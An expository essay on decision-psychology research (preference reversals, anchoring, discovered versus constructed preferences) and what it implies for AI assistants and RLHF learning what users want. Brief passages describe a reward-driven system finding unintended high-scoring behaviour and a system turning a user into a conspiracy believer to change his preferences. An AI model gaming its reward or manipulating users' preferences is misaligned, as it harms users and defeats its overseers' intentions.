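# Whether People Have Pre-Existing Preferences for an AI Assistant to Discover

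## What it means to have a preference before being asked

To help a person well, an AI assistant needs some idea of what they want. Much AI research assumes that people already have stable preferences, stored in the mind, which they reveal when they choose. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject this assumption in *Constructive Alignment*, and a large literature supports them. Psychologists who study decisions have argued for half a century that people often form a preference while being asked about it. An assistant that asks may therefore help create the preference it is trying to learn.

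Suppose a user is choosing between two flats at the same rent. Flat A has 45 square metres and is 25 minutes from her office. Flat B has 65 square metres and is 50 minutes away. She has never weighed commuting time against space, because every place she has rented was small and close to work. She asks an assistant which flat to take, and it asks whether she cares more about a short commute or more space. She thinks for a few seconds and says space. We can't tell from the transcript whether the question revealed a ranking she already held or prompted her to form one. If it prompted her to form one, a different opening question might have led her to the opposite ranking.

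### What the assistant is trying to learn

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economic theory assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent between them (Slovic, 1995, *The Construction of Preference*). On that assumption, the user had a preference about these flats before she saw them.

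Basic values are more general. She may care about independence or time with friends, neither of which is specific to flats. Kanwal and Tran treat abstract values such as security and achievement as one layer of what people want, alongside momentary wants, practical goals and commitments tied to identity. They cite research that finds a small set of such values across cultures. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference, such as a survey or the assistant's question about room.

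Engineers often give an AI system its aim as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. Rules written by hand tend to go wrong. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how this usually happens. The designer writes a simple rule, the system finds an easy behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended, and the designer has to complicate the rule. The alternative is value learning, in which the system infers what people want from their behaviour, ratings or conversation, and acts on what it has inferred.

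For language models, the dominant method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare two outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their marks. Developers then train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that this method assumes that each rater has a preference about the outputs, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the marks of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. They accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one output is plainly better than the other. They doubt it for ambiguous or value-laden judgments, such as whether a piece of controversial advice is appropriate. A rater who has never thought about such a question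 is in much the same position as the user with her flats.

All of this would be simplest if there were an uninfluenced target, meaning a fact about what the person wants that does not depend on what the assistant says or does. Armstrong and colleagues give the idea a precise form. They call a learning process uninfluenceable when it assigns probabilities to reward functions like this:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every μ

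Here R is a candidate reward function, h is the record of everything the system has done and observed, and μ is one possible description of the world, including how the people in it would answer. The published formula also includes symbols for the system's starting assumptions. P(R | μ) is the chance that R is the right reward function if the world is as μ describes. This does not depend on the system's actions, which affect only P(μ | h), the system's estimate of which world it is in. The system can therefore collect better or worse evidence about the right reward function, but it cannot change which function is right.

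Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine, asks one parent, and adopts the answer. If the parents are certain to agree, the answer already exists, and asking either one reveals it. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, which they say is not really learning at all. Both cases are possible with the flats. Perhaps the user would say "room" whether the assistant opened with a map of the train line or with photographs of the living rooms. But if the map would lead her to A and the photographs to B, the assistant's choice of opening determines which flat she picks.

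This differs from changing a preference that somebody already has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob who, in his natural state, wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories, but would always want to see them once the system had made him a believer. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state. His preference in that state is at least a candidate for what he wanted before anyone interfered, though one can argue about how much authority it deserves. The flat-hunter may have no such earlier ranking for the assistant to respect.

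### The three umpires

In 1990, Tversky and Thaler wrote about experiments in which people's rankings flip depending on how they are asked. They laid out the possible positions with a story about baseball umpires, who rule whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. Slovic opened his own paper with the passage.

On one view, people's values exist before anyone asks about them, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, with some error. An assistant that took this view would ask the user about the flats several times, in different ways, and average out the errors. In *Knowing What You Want*, first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called it an article of faith among students of judgment that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions draw them out neutrally. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing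 with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), preference elicitation in AI often assumes that each person has well-defined, consistent preferences and answers in line with them, apart from random noise. The paper adds that correcting for people's biases requires a true value that the bias hides, and that it is unclear whether such values correspond to anything real.

On one view, people have preferences before they are asked and know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, so an assistant only has to ask once. This seems right for much of daily life. Someone who takes her coffee black every morning does not have to work out whether she wants milk.

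The third umpire disagrees with the other two, saying, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people commonly construct their values when asked about them, and Tversky and Thaler thought this view best fitted the research they were reviewing. Slovic agrees, chiefly because ways of asking that should be equivalent often produce different rankings. He limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. His examples include jobs, surgical treatments and homes, so the user's choice between two flats is close to a standard case. For choices like these, he writes, people do not read their preferences off a "master list".

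In the baseball story, the ball has already crossed the plate at some height before the umpire makes his call, and the call does not change its path. Even if a pitch becomes a strike only when he calls it, he is ruling on a path the ball has already taken. Similarly, a person who has not yet ranked two flats could already have many settled likes, dislikes and commitments that bear on the choice.

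### What "constructed" can mean

The word "constructed" is used for several claims, and people arguing about preferences often switch between them. In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish two. The first is that a preference changes with the context, meaning everything about the occasion except the option itself, such as the wording or the other options on offer. They contend that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every aspect of judgment and choice. The second is that a person calculates the preference when choosing. Many preferences are constructed in this sense too, so it is more useful to ask how much the person calculates, which depends on their goals, mental limits and experience.

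Both are compatible with an assistant discovering a person's preferences. A stronger claim, that nothing about the person settled the answer before the question was asked, threatens the idea of discovery.

The stronger claim does not follow from the fact that people calculate. Someone asked for 17 × 24 will almost certainly have to work it out, perhaps as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, or as 24 × 10 plus 24 × 7. Either way she gets 408, which was the answer before anyone asked. Nor does the stronger claim follow from the fact that context affects what people say. Late at night, or with someone talking in the background, she may well say 398, but the product is still 408. So a reply can be constructed in both of the senses that Warren and colleagues distinguish even when the question has a fixed answer. The umpires leave this case out, because their multiplication table stands for what people know directly,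 and 17 × 24 is outside the table that most people learn.

Choosing between the flats is like working out 17 × 24 if the user's basic values, tastes and habits already determine the answer. Flat B has 20 more square metres but adds 25 minutes to the journey each way, so the two flats tie if she would accept at most 1.25 minutes of extra travel for each extra square metre. Suppose her values, tastes and habits together set that limit at one minute. Then the extra space is worth only 20 minutes of travel to her, and flat A is better for her even if she has never done the sum. If she tells the assistant she would choose the extra room, she is making the same kind of mistake as someone who says 17 × 24 is 398.

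Suppose the preferences she brings fix the rate only loosely, between half a minute and one minute per square metre. The space is then worth between 10 and 20 minutes, and A still wins at every rate in the range. A person can therefore have an answer waiting without having an exact rate of exchange. But if the range runs from one minute to one and a half, the space is worth between 20 and 30 minutes. Since 25 falls inside that range, her preferences don't settle the choice. She isn't indifferent either, because then one more square metre in flat B would tip her towards it. With 21 square metres, the space is worth between 21 and 31.5 minutes, and the question stays open. Her preferences are incomplete in the economists' sense. The psychologist Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, thought this was normal because people have many goals with no common measure, so they may be able to order their options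 only partially.

A widely shared description of preference construction fits all of these versions of the user. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values, picking up cues from a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Those basic values could lead to the same preference however a person reasons from them, as multiplication gives the same result by any method, or they could leave the preference partly undetermined, so that it depends on the cues. The difference matters a great deal for the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that, because people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, an AI system should treat preferences as evidence about those things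 and not as the target. Even if a person's preferences are good evidence of their values, those values may not determine a choice between A and B.

A limited form of the stronger claim has some direct support. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) argues that people hold strong values for things like clean air but have no dollar amounts for those values until they construct them in answering a survey. It cites a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had already had dollar values in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death caused by alcohol averaged 0.91 of the standard in the first group and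 0.89 in the second, which implies losses of about $910,000 and $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94.

Gregory and colleagues favour the reading that people had a firm sense of which deaths were worse but no sense of what any of them was worth in dollars. They allow that there may be other explanations. For example, respondents may have paid little attention to the size of the standard. The comparison is also between groups, so no single person contradicted herself. Still, the pattern suggests that, with the flats, the user may know very well that she hates crowded trains and loves having people to stay, but have no rate for trading minutes against square metres.

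None of this would make her irrational. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) complain that researchers often confuse the claim that people construct preferences with the claim that the results are incoherent. No principle of rationality requires a person to have a value ready for every possible object, and she could construct her preferences on the spot and still be perfectly consistent. They add that context often carries information. A listener who hears a treatment described by its survival rate tends to infer, often correctly, that it does better than the usual one. In the same way, a user whose assistant mentions the train journey first may conclude that the journey is unusually bad. Her answer then changes because she believes something new about the flat, even though her values are the same.

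An unsettled answer is also different from a non-attitude, survey researchers' term for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who has to score a routine greeting, which offers nothing to have a preference about. The user, by contrast, has plenty to go on. If she says room, the assistant learns at least that space was one of the things that mattered to her at that moment, though it cannot yet tell whether space would matter as much tomorrow or after a different question.

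So even on the stronger claim, some things about her are settled before she types anything: what she cares about in general, the limits of what she would put up with, and perhaps the fact that photographs would lead her to one flat and a map to the other. The questions are what exactly is fixed about a person before the conversation begins, and whether that is enough for the assistant to aim at. It might be enough to determine which flat the assistant should recommend, or only enough to rule out a third flat that is both smaller and further away.

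## How the way of asking changes the answer

An assistant could ask a user which of two flats she prefers, or ask how much rent she would pay for each and compare the figures. If she already ranks one flat above the other, both methods should put the same flat on top. This requirement, that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking, is called procedure invariance. Slovic compares it to weighing two objects, where the same one turns out heavier whether we put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or put each on a sliding scale and compare the readings. People often violate procedure invariance by choosing one option but putting a higher price on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

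### Two bets worth nine chips each

In 1968, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people choosing between gambles gave most weight to the chances of winning and losing, while people pricing gambles gave most weight to the amounts of money. The two psychologists reasoned that they could therefore design pairs of gambles that people would rank one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. They tested this in several studies, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair consisted of a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a low probability of a large one:

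- P bet: 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips, 1/12 chance of losing 24
- $ bet: 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips, 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The P bet gives (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 108/12, and the $ bet gives (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 108/12.

Each player chose between the bets and later named the lowest price she would accept for each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even among the players who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

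A cautious player can reasonably prefer the P bet even though the averages are equal, but then she should also want more money for giving it up than for giving up the $ bet. Suppose she prefers the P bet, yet says it is worth 8 chips and the $ bet 14. If she trades on those answers, she will pay 14 chips for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet, and sell the P bet for 8. She then has no bet and 6 fewer chips than she started with, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could take money in this way from people who stuck to their answers.

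The reversals also appeared in experiments run by economists, who had reason to hope that the finding was a quirk of psychologists' experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as far as economics was concerned. They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They used special incentives to raise motivation, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for task order, tested whether people were inflating their prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes further, and one, Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant. He still found a substantial number of reversals, though somewhat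 fewer.

### What kind of inconsistency it is

One possible explanation is that people's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle. A player might prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to 11 chips, and 11 chips to the P bet. Her prices would then accurately reflect her preferences. Alternatively, her prices might not match the choices she would make between a bet and cash, in which case procedure invariance has failed.

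Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart. They looked at reversals where a cash amount they had set in advance fell between the person's two prices, and had the person choose between that cash and each bet. The player who priced the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14 might face a choice between 11 chips and each bet. Given that she has already chosen the P bet over the $ bet, her answers have four possible meanings:

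| 11 chips or the $ bet? | 11 chips or the P bet? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | 11 chips | Her preferences run in a circle |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | She overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| 11 chips | P bet | She did both |

According to Slovic's account of the study, between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, which was the usual rate. Of the reversal patterns, 10% were intransitive and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the patterns.

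So most of these people didn't have circular preferences that an assistant could learn one pair at a time. Their ranking depended on whether they chose or named a price. "Overpriced" means only that a person asked more for the bet than the amount of cash she would choose over it. Slovic cautions against taking the word to mean that the choice was right and the price was wrong. Her answers are equally consistent with the price showing how much she values the bet and the choice undervaluing it.

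### Why prices favour the long shot

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency for a feature to carry more weight when people have to answer in the same units. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money. Someone pricing the $ bet can start from the 79 chips she might win and adjust down for the poor odds and the possible loss. With the P bet, she starts from 12. Converting a 2/12 chance into a number of chips takes extra mental work, so her adjustment is rough and the price stays too close to the starting point. Having to answer in chips also draws her attention to the chips. When she chooses between the bets, she doesn't need to produce a number, and a big prize has less of an advantage.

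If compatibility contributes to reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes are not money. The three psychologists gave participants some pairs of bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with the others. That supports compatibility as a cause, though it leaves many reversals unexplained. Schkade and Johnson used software to record how long people looked at each part of a bet. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing, but there was little difference when they did not.

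Confusion about probability can't fully explain these reversals either, because Tversky and colleagues found them with no gamble involved. They offered participants $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they gave the later one a higher immediate cash value. Over half the responses were reversals.

### Why choices favour the most important feature

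How people are asked to state a preference also affects which option they favour. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked respondents to choose between two road safety programmes, X and Y. Programme X would save more lives, but at a higher cost per life saved, and 67% chose it. In a task called matching, other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in a figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Suppose a respondent answered that X would be as attractive as Y if it cost $30 million. X actually cost $55 million in the problem, so she should prefer Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of respondents in the matching groups favoured X. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 63% of people would have contradicted themselves had they done both tasks.

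The researchers explained the gap by what they called prominence, meaning that the more important feature weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. Someone choosing between the programmes can simply pick the one that saves more lives. This is easier than deciding how many millions a life is worth, and easier to defend to herself and to others. Someone filling in a missing figure has to make that trade-off to arrive at an amount. Slovic had seen the effect within individuals in 1975. He asked people to match pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and later to choose between the options they had made equal. If they valued both equally, they should have chosen roughly at random, but they tended to choose the one that did better on the feature they thought more important.

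Scale compatibility and prominence can work together. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to say how much money each improvement was worth. People tended to choose the cleaner air, which has nobler reasons in its favor, but to put a higher price on the computer, which is something people normally buy. Forty-one percent of respondents reversed their preference in this way.

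The flats could easily produce the same result. Suppose the user thinks commuting matters more than space. If the assistant asks her to choose, she may take flat A because it is closer to work. If it asks how long the commute from flat B would have to be for the two flats to be equally good, she might say 55 minutes. That would mean she accepts 30 extra minutes for 20 extra square metres, or 1.5 minutes per square metre. Flat B is 50 minutes away, so that answer implies she prefers B. Neither answer has to be a mistake. If her tastes and values don't fix the rate more precisely than between 1 and 1.5 minutes per square metre, the way the assistant asks determines which flat she chooses.

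Developers of language models also have to pick a method, and in RLHF the raters usually choose between responses. If the prominence effect applies to these raters, they will give more weight to the quality they consider most important, perhaps accuracy, and less to brevity or tone, than they would if they had to say how much accuracy they would trade for either. This prediction comes from experiments on gambles, typists and road safety, none of which involved people rating a chatbot.

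### The case that people discover what they want

A player who prices an unfamiliar gamble once, and never finds out whether the price was a mistake, isn't in a good position to report what she wants. Perhaps preference reversals are errors, like getting 17 × 24 wrong, and people would stop making them if they had the chance to learn.

Preference reversals persisted when Knez and Smith let participants trade their bets in an experimental market. But Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared market and non-market versions of the tasks to find out which features were responsible.

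Plott, who had helped to confirm the effect in 1979, proposed in 1996 what became known as the discovered preference hypothesis. According to *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the hypothesis holds that people may have underlying preferences they can't immediately access. Their early answers in an unfamiliar task contain errors and biases. If those errors have bad consequences in the market, people correct them, and their behaviour comes to express the preferences they had from the start. On this view, the Las Vegas results show how people answer before they have learnt to answer well. Reversals would then not undermine the idea that users have preferences for an assistant to discover, but the assistant would have to give them practice and honest feedback before trusting their answers.

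Some of the evidence fits this well. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people who had lost money through preference reversals became more consistent on new tasks as well, even hypothetical ones where the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by putting lower prices on the long shots. Tversky and colleagues had traced most reversals to overpriced long shots, so experience seemed to be correcting the main cause of the reversals.

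### Learning a preference or following the price

The market results have at least two other explanations. Chu and Chu made inconsistent participants carry out the losing cycle of trades, and when the same tasks came round again, participants soon gave answers that nobody could exploit. But a player can stop the losses either by lowering her price for the $ bet or by choosing the $ bet in the first place, so she learns to make her answers agree without learning which of them was right. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, add that people rarely meet such an obvious money pump outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks.

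The other explanation is what the same three economists call shaping. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, they suggest that people may adjust their preferences in response to market prices, whereas the usual assumption is that trading teaches people what they already preferred. Shaping could make reversals disappear without anyone discovering an existing preference. Many of the early experiments used auctions in which the market price was the second-lowest price that any seller asked. That price is below what most sellers want, so if people drift towards it, their asking prices fall. Prices for the $ bet have further to fall, because its large prize leaves room for high asking prices, and as they fall, reversals become less common. Loomes and colleagues note that asking prices in Cox and Grether's auctions followed earlier market prices. They also describe the published result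 as a reduction in reversals, whereas Slovic, citing an unpublished version, had written that reversals disappeared.

To remove the downward pull, Loomes and colleagues used auctions in which the market price was the median of the group's bids or asking prices. Their 175 participants traded a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4, with six rounds for each auction, and chose between the two lotteries at the end. If participants had been making random slips, the usual reversal (choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher) should have been about as common as its opposite. It was much more common, and six rounds did little to change that:

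| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling prices, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying prices, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly for both kinds of price. But repetition did narrow the usual gap between what people demand to sell a thing and the lower amount they would pay to buy it. By the end of the six rounds, this gap was no longer statistically significant in the market prices.

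A defender of discovered preferences can object that a market doesn't punish every mistake. Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to its owner and she asks for £4. If the market price is £6, she sells at £6, just as she would have if she had asked for £3, so she has no reason to change. Markets put pressure mainly on people whose valuations are close to the price, and individual reversals could persist among everyone else. Loomes and colleagues accept this, so they looked for reversals in the market prices themselves, but found too few for a useful statistical test. Selling reversals fell markedly, but buying reversals did not. The individual counts are strong evidence that ordinary trading leaves many people inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they have no preference to discover.

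Discovery and shaping are hard to separate because they usually push people the same way. Suppose a lottery is worth £4 to its owner, she asks for £7, and the market price is £5. She misses a chance to sell at a profit, so next time she asks for less. Her new price is closer both to what the lottery is worth to her and to the market price. Anyone watching the market sees the same change whether she has learnt from her mistake or copied the market price.

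Isoni and colleagues avoided this problem by changing people's expectations before trading began. They gave 204 students a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, which is worth £3.45 on average. The students had to predict the market price in another group by picking a range from a list. Every list covered all the possible prices, but one started with "£20 or more" and went down, while the other started with £1 to £2 and went up, and their middle ranges were also far apart. The lists contained no information about what the lottery was worth to any particular student. The researchers assigned students to the lists at random, so the two groups should have had similar underlying preferences. If trading uncovers those preferences, the market prices should converge.

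In the first round, before anyone had seen a market price, the median asking price was £10.05 among students who saw the high list and £5.40 among those who saw the low one. (The means were closer, at £12.11 and £10.21.) The average market prices in that round were £10.19 and £6.90. After eight rounds they had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, which narrowed the gap from £3.29 to £1.95, but it was still statistically significant. The researchers estimated that prices were heading towards £6.35 and £4.75, which suggests that a gap would have remained in a longer experiment, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

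They also found a way to show people market prices without punishing their mistakes. They put owners of a poor lottery, worth £3.40 on average, into a market with owners of a much better one, and kept the price between £7 and £9. Most owners of the poor lottery could expect to sell at a large profit whether they asked for £3 or £6, so they had no reason to change their asking prices. If those prices rose anyway, that would be shaping. The researchers then moved them into markets where everyone had the same poor lottery and asking too much could lose them a sale. Valuations followed the earlier prices. Punishing mistakes sometimes weakened the effect but did not remove it.

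Isoni and colleagues conclude that it would be too extreme to call preferences completely malleable. They think people bring underlying preferences of some form, but that irrelevant cues can have a lasting effect on them. The two groups of students did give closer answers when mistakes became costly, which fits that view. Plott may therefore be right that experience corrects something, even though the wording of a list still affected the answers after eight rounds of trading.

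The user with two flats will get much less practice than these students. She may move every few years, and she won't get eight rounds to find out that she asked the wrong price for space. An assistant could ask her about the flats many times, but if it also mentions what similar tenants pay, that figure could influence her as the market price influenced the students. If her answers settled after a few rounds, the assistant couldn't tell from that alone whether she had worked out what she wanted or had moved towards the figure it gave her.

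## How consistent answers can grow from an arbitrary start

Suppose an assistant works with the same user for months, and she always wants more space in return for a longer journey and gives the same reply when a question is repeated. She may have had this preference all along, or she may have given a nearly arbitrary first answer, remembered it, and kept her later answers in line with it.

### Prices from a social security number

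Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 MBA students at MIT. They showed the students six products without mentioning retail prices. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number (a US government ID number), said whether she would buy each product for that many dollars, and then named the most she would pay for it. The offers were real. A random device decided which of her answers might count. If it was the price she had named, a second random draw set the price, and she bought the product only if the drawn price was below her own. Her figure never set what she paid, so she had no reason to understate it.

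The students' average prices for four of the products were:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

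Prices in each column tend to rise with a number that has nothing to do with the product, but the order within each row makes sense. Every group valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one, as did more than 95% of the individual students. Yet the students with the highest numbers would pay more for the ordinary wine than any other group would pay for the rare one.

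Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that a person's answers fit together, but around a level that could easily have been different. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, it falls inside both ranges, so her tastes don't determine whether she would buy either bottle at that price. Suppose she says yes to the ordinary wine at $25. That answer sets a precedent, and because the rare wine must be worth more, both of her prices will end up at $25 or above. The user whose tastes only narrow her rate to between 1 and 1.5 minutes per square metre is in the same position before her first question about flats.

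### Putting a price on an unpleasant noise

The students might have taken the number as a hint about what the products cost, or not known how much they would enjoy them. Ariely and colleagues therefore tested something that people could sample in full and that has no market price. They played 132 people, most of them MIT students, 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and did not ask the rest either question. Over nine trials, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

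The 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average to hear the noise, and the 50-cent group wanted 60. The gap remained after nine trials. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, and the average price rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Anyone who saw only one person's answers would have found orderly prices and no sign that an earlier question had set how high they were.

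A version with sounds ten times as long shows how a consistent set of prices can grow from one answer. Half of the 90 participants priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise in that order, and half priced them in reverse. Those who began with 100 seconds asked for $3.78, while those who began with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, only about a third more for six times as much noise. The first group then raised its price as the sounds got longer, reaching $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the second lowered its price as they got shorter, reaching $2.01 for 100 seconds. The two groups priced the same 300-second sound at $5.56 and $3.65, respectively.

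In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds. Before pricing each one, they considered a hypothetical payment. Some considered 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the third sound, students who had just considered 90 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had just considered 10 cents asked for 63. The first amount had affected their prices more than the latest one, even though they had considered the first amount with a different sound. If they had treated the amounts as information about what the sounds were worth, the order should not have mattered.

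Some of people's feelings about the noise did not depend on the anchor (a figure that pulls later estimates towards it). After the experiment with the long sounds, participants ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances. On average, they placed it between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding that the milk was off, and the anchor made no detectable difference to the ranking. Similarly, people in the survey judged which deaths were worse but had no dollar amounts for them.

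Trade-offs that don't involve money can be arbitrary too, so an assistant can't avoid the problem by not asking about prices. Ariely and colleagues also had 59 people trade the noise against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162. The exchange rate between two experiences was as easy to shift as a price, and trading minutes on a train for square metres of floor space involves the same kind of rate.

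### How much of the effect survives

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran similar studies at UCLA, using random numbers from a computer as anchors (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, 2012). When 79 students named selling prices for six goods, the correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. When another 78 students named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. The anchors had no effect on prices for lotteries.

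Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, compared with 50% more in the original, and a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). They argue that a surprising first result is often a false positive and that a few independent replications make it far more credible. They also report that the data from the original experiment are lost, and they object that the key test's 126 degrees of freedom imply more people than the two groups can have contained. That objection may be unfair, because the experiment had 132 people in six conditions, and a test that estimated its margin of error from all of them would have 132 − 6 = 126 degrees of freedom.

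Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna data were consistent with the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in Bologna and 0.94 at MIT, but the margin of error around the Bologna figure reached 0.64, which would be a sizeable effect. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much. They also examined the distribution of the original p-values. If researchers had found nothing and published only their lucky results, the values should not cluster far below the usual 0.05 threshold. Four of the five original studies had p-values below 0.01 and the other was below 0.02, which makes selective reporting an unlikely explanation. The reply shows that Bologna did not refute the original result, but it doesn't explain the near-zero correlations at UCLA.

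Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, looked for the cause of the disagreement in three new experiments. They compared social security digits with numbers from a shuffled deck, classes with laboratories, and a lesson about demand with an announced experiment. None of these made a significant difference. The anchors worked throughout, even when each product had its own number and when students first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across 30 product valuations pooled from five studies, including the UCLA one, the average correlation was 0.27, and people offered about 23 cents more for each extra dollar in the anchor.

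At that rate, an anchor $50 higher adds about $11.50 to what someone will pay. A correlation of 0.27 means the anchor accounts for only about 7% of the variation in prices (0.27² ≈ 0.07). Some of the remaining variation may well come from how much each person wants the product.

The anchors also worked best when they fell within the range of prices that people were likely to give. In one of the new experiments, 91% of students would pay less than $25 for a box of chocolates, so anchors of $25 and $75 were both too high. For a keyboard, the same two anchors were at the 24th and 91st percentiles of what students would pay, which left more room for them to affect the answers. This fits the idea that an arbitrary number can shift people's answers within a range but is less able to push them outside it. But it explains only a little of the gap between UCLA and the other studies.

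Since then, the case for the effect has weakened in one respect. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, registered their plan in advance and had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a die to produce a price for a bottle of wine. Those with high rolls asked for 4% to 7% more than those with low rolls, a difference well within chance. They estimated that each extra euro in the anchor raised the asking price by 2 cents, and even the top of the margin of error, 14 cents, is lower than the average Yoon and colleagues had found. People may discount a number they have just rolled themselves, although drawing a card is about as plainly random, and the card numbers did affect prices.

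A larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects from all kinds of anchoring research. The average difference between high and low anchors was 0.83 standard deviations, but effects were smaller or absent for random numbers and for tasks with incentives, both of which were features of the social security experiment. Brzozowicz (2020), in *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, found that the only anchor to affect what people would pay for a cosmetic product was the real price of a similar one. So a modest effect is likely in many settings, and there may be none when people can see that a number is meaningless. But an assistant's numbers rarely look meaningless, and if it asks whether a 40-minute commute would be too long, the user may reasonably assume that it chose 40 for a reason.

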